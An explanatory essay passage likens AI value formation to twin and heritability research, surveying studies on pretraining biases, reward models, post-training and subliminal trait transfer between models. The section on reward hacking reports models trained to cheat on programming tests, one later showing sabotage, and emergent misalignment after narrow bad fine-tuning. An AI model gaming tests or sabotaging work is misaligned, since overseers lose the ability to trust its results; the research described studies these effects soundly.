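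Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found such leanings in two small pretrained models, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 2 2B. They used prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked possible answers by the probability each model gave them. Words about individual achievement, such as "success", ranked higher in Llama than in Gemma, while words about relationships, such as "love", ranked lower.

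### The nearest thing to a twin study

Twin researchers have to work with the families that exist, but AI researchers can choose both the models they start with and the training each one gets. They could take several pretrained models, train each under several rewards and on several sets of examples, and repeat every combination with different random starts. Then they could ask all the finished models the same questions about values. Lewontin thought nobody could measure reaction norms for complex human traits, but this design would directly measure the equivalent for the models' values.

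The results would still depend on which rewards and texts the researchers chose. Suppose the choice of reward moves a model's score for respect for authority 1 point above or below average, the choice of pretraining text moves it 2 points, and the random start moves it 1 point. If the effects add up, the variances are 1, 4 and 1, so the choice of reward accounts for 1/6 of the variance, or 17%. If the two rewards differed twice as much, it would account for 4/9, or 44%.

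Nobody seems to have published the whole experiment for values. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, came close with 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions, with three random starts for each combination. They then compared how well the models' biases grouped by pretrained model and by instructions, using a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. The score was 0.104 for pretrained model, 0.028 for instructions and 0.014 for random groups.

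Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. Other developers' fine-tuned versions of two more models showed the same pattern. But 0.104 is a loose grouping, and the two main models differ in design and size as well as training text. The random start also mattered, with some biases near zero after one run and much larger after another. The study also used no rewards.

Christian and colleagues tested *reward models*, which developers use because they often can't write down a formula for a good answer. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and use its scores as the reward for training another model. Reward models usually start out as language models, and Christian and colleagues trained some from Llama and some from Gemma on identical comparisons. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between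 the Llama and Gemma models over love versus achievement narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of that gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons, which still did not close the gap between either model and Qwen, a Chinese model.

So part of what a reward favours can come from text the designers never meant as a statement of their values. These results cover only two dimensions of value and mostly one-word answers. The researchers also fixed the random starts, so they can't say how much the gaps would vary by chance.

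Later training can change a model's values more when it deals with values directly. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on example answers established a model's values, and that training on widely used sets of comparisons between better and worse answers then changed them very little. In those sets, both answers expressed much the same values. When the researchers widened the difference in values, training on the comparisons could override what the model had learned from the examples.

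Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions more precisely. They used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. They built 11 training sets, in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and applied five sequences of training methods to three pretrained models. How far a model exaggerated the imbalance in its examples depended more on the sequence than on the pretrained model. This doesn't contradict Itzhak and colleagues' findings, because Liu and colleagues taught opinions deliberately, while Itzhak and colleagues didn't choose their instructions to teach particular biases.

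The researchers also tested whether further training could undo a model's political leaning. They started with 11 versions of one model, trained to agree with Democrats between 0% and 99% of the time. Further training on a roughly balanced set of examples brought every version back to the middle. Training on comparisons between answers left more of the original leaning, and an extreme version needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to return to the middle. For some training sequences that included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, no mixture of opinions restored the balance.

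The likely reason is that GRPO learns from differences in reward between the model's own answers. If a model gives the same answer nearly every time, it has little to learn from. Byrnes's Alice is in a similar position, since she can't find authoritarian ideas rewarding until she meets some. Another reader of his essay suggests that people could never try every way of living in one lifetime, so early surroundings may have lasting effects even if learning never stops.

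### When a reward teaches something else

A model is *reward hacking* when it earns its reward without doing what the designers wanted. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. They then gave it new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%.

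The researchers had also trained other copies of the model to follow a written constitution, which included a rule against gaming evaluations. This resembles giving identical twins different upbringings and then the same job. These copies still learned to cheat on the programming tasks, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the constitution. But on short writing tasks unlike those in the training, they cheated less than the ordinary model did after the same rewards, so they had kept some of what they learned earlier.

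Reward hacking can also lead to other bad behavior. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks sometimes misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage, when tested. The designers had rewarded passing tests and had never rewarded sabotage. Certain countermeasures reduced the effect. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar results from training on low-stakes cheating, again only in some cases. These results fit Byrnes's modest conclusion, because the reward had wide effects that nobody specified, and they count against expecting a reward to produce only the intended value.

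How this kind of training spreads depends partly on what the model was like beforehand. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on narrow sets of bad answers, such as risky financial advice. This made the models' answers to unrelated questions more harmful, but by much more for some questions than others. The models' internal responses to the questions before this training predicted 20–50% of the variation between questions in how good the answers were afterwards. Different sets of training examples also led to different patterns. But the researchers used example answers instead of rewards, so the result may not carry over to reward hacking.

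### Traits that pass between models

Researchers comparing rewards would also have to make sure that their models don't learn from each other. In a 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues, a "teacher" model with a preference for a certain animal wrote sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes acquired the preference, although the numbers never mentioned the animal. This is called *subliminal learning*. They found no transfer between models that started with different random weights, which suggested that teacher and student had to start with the same weights.

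Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* by varying the random start and the order of the pretraining data separately. They used versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and counted how many students liked the animal more than every student in a comparison group whose teachers had no such preference. By chance, more than 5% of students would rarely do so.

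| What teacher and student shared | Students above the whole comparison group | Median increase among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Random start, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not random start | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Sharing a random start helped preferences pass between models, but it wasn't necessary. Preferences passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs, in 14% of runs. In OLMo models, sharing the random start mattered no more than sharing the pretraining text, so the large advantage of a shared start in Pythia may not hold for other models.

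Part of the explanation is how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies but no meaningful order. Students still acquired 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia, compared with 5–36% in OLMo. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the phenomenon to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. But Tang and colleagues also found it in Pythia when they trained all the weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

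These animal preferences are trivial, and the models are tiny by current standards. Liu and colleagues found that political leanings, which are closer to values, also passed from one model to another through training data that contained no explicit opinion questions. An experimenter who overlooked this could attribute a similarity between models to the reward when it came from shared training data, much as a twin researcher might attribute a similarity to genes when one twin had persuaded the other.

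### Design proposals from the human case

Byrnes would consider copying human social drives, an approach he called "social-instinct AGI" in 2022 and described as one of two paths forward, alongside "controlled AGI" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level abilities). Designers would build something like our social drives into an AI's reward function, presumably including Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and let it learn values from them. The human case is somewhat encouraging, because most people come to care about others without anybody programming them to. But the high heritability of callousness in seven-year-olds suggests that ordinary genetic differences can leave a child with much less concern for others. Designers would have to get the strength of each drive right, but heritability estimates can't tell them what it should be, and nobody has yet found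 the brain circuits to copy.

Pope would copy the whole process by which values form, as far as possible. He compares photographing a painting with painting a copy of it. The photograph captures the colours more accurately, but the painter also reproduces things nobody thought to record, such as the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint. Pope would rather imitate the painter because he worries most about parts of human values that we don't know we have. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that a method that could pull an AI toward whatever people want would be less likely to leave anything out, because the people would still be there. Pope doubted that any method could aim an AI at an arbitrary goal.

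The analogy is a good argument against relying on a list of values. But the human process produces devout people, rebels and a few people who hardly care about anyone, so copying it doesn't determine which values an AI will end up with. The process also needs the right rewards. In *The shard theory of human values* (summarised by CHAI under the same title), Pope and Turner describe someone whose reward system responds when a friend smiles. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit, so the person becomes more likely to see that friend again. An AI that found nothing rewarding about a smile could go through the same learning process without forming a friendship. Pope's proposal therefore depends on knowing which rewards to copy, which is the question Byrnes is trying to answer.

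Miller instead wants designers to build AI that serves people whose values differ, partly for genetic reasons. Copying human drives would not guarantee this, and Approval Reward might work against it by teaching an AI to adopt the values of whoever's approval it got most often. Ordinary training has a similar problem. In Liu and colleagues' study, models trained on examples that favoured one group 70 to 30 typically favoured that group more than 70% of the time on the questions the training covered. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed closer to the original proportions.

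Heritability adds little to Miller's moral point. A woman who values order because of her upbringing has as much claim to an AI that respects her values as one who values it because she was a fearful child. But heritability may help predict what happens if millions of people take advice from the same few models. If the models give everybody similar advice, people's environments will vary less, and heritability will rise as it does in a country with uniform upbringing. If the models adapt to each user, they can also raise heritability, just as young conservatives' choice of friends and news sources can. In either case, heritability could rise without people's values becoming any more inborn.
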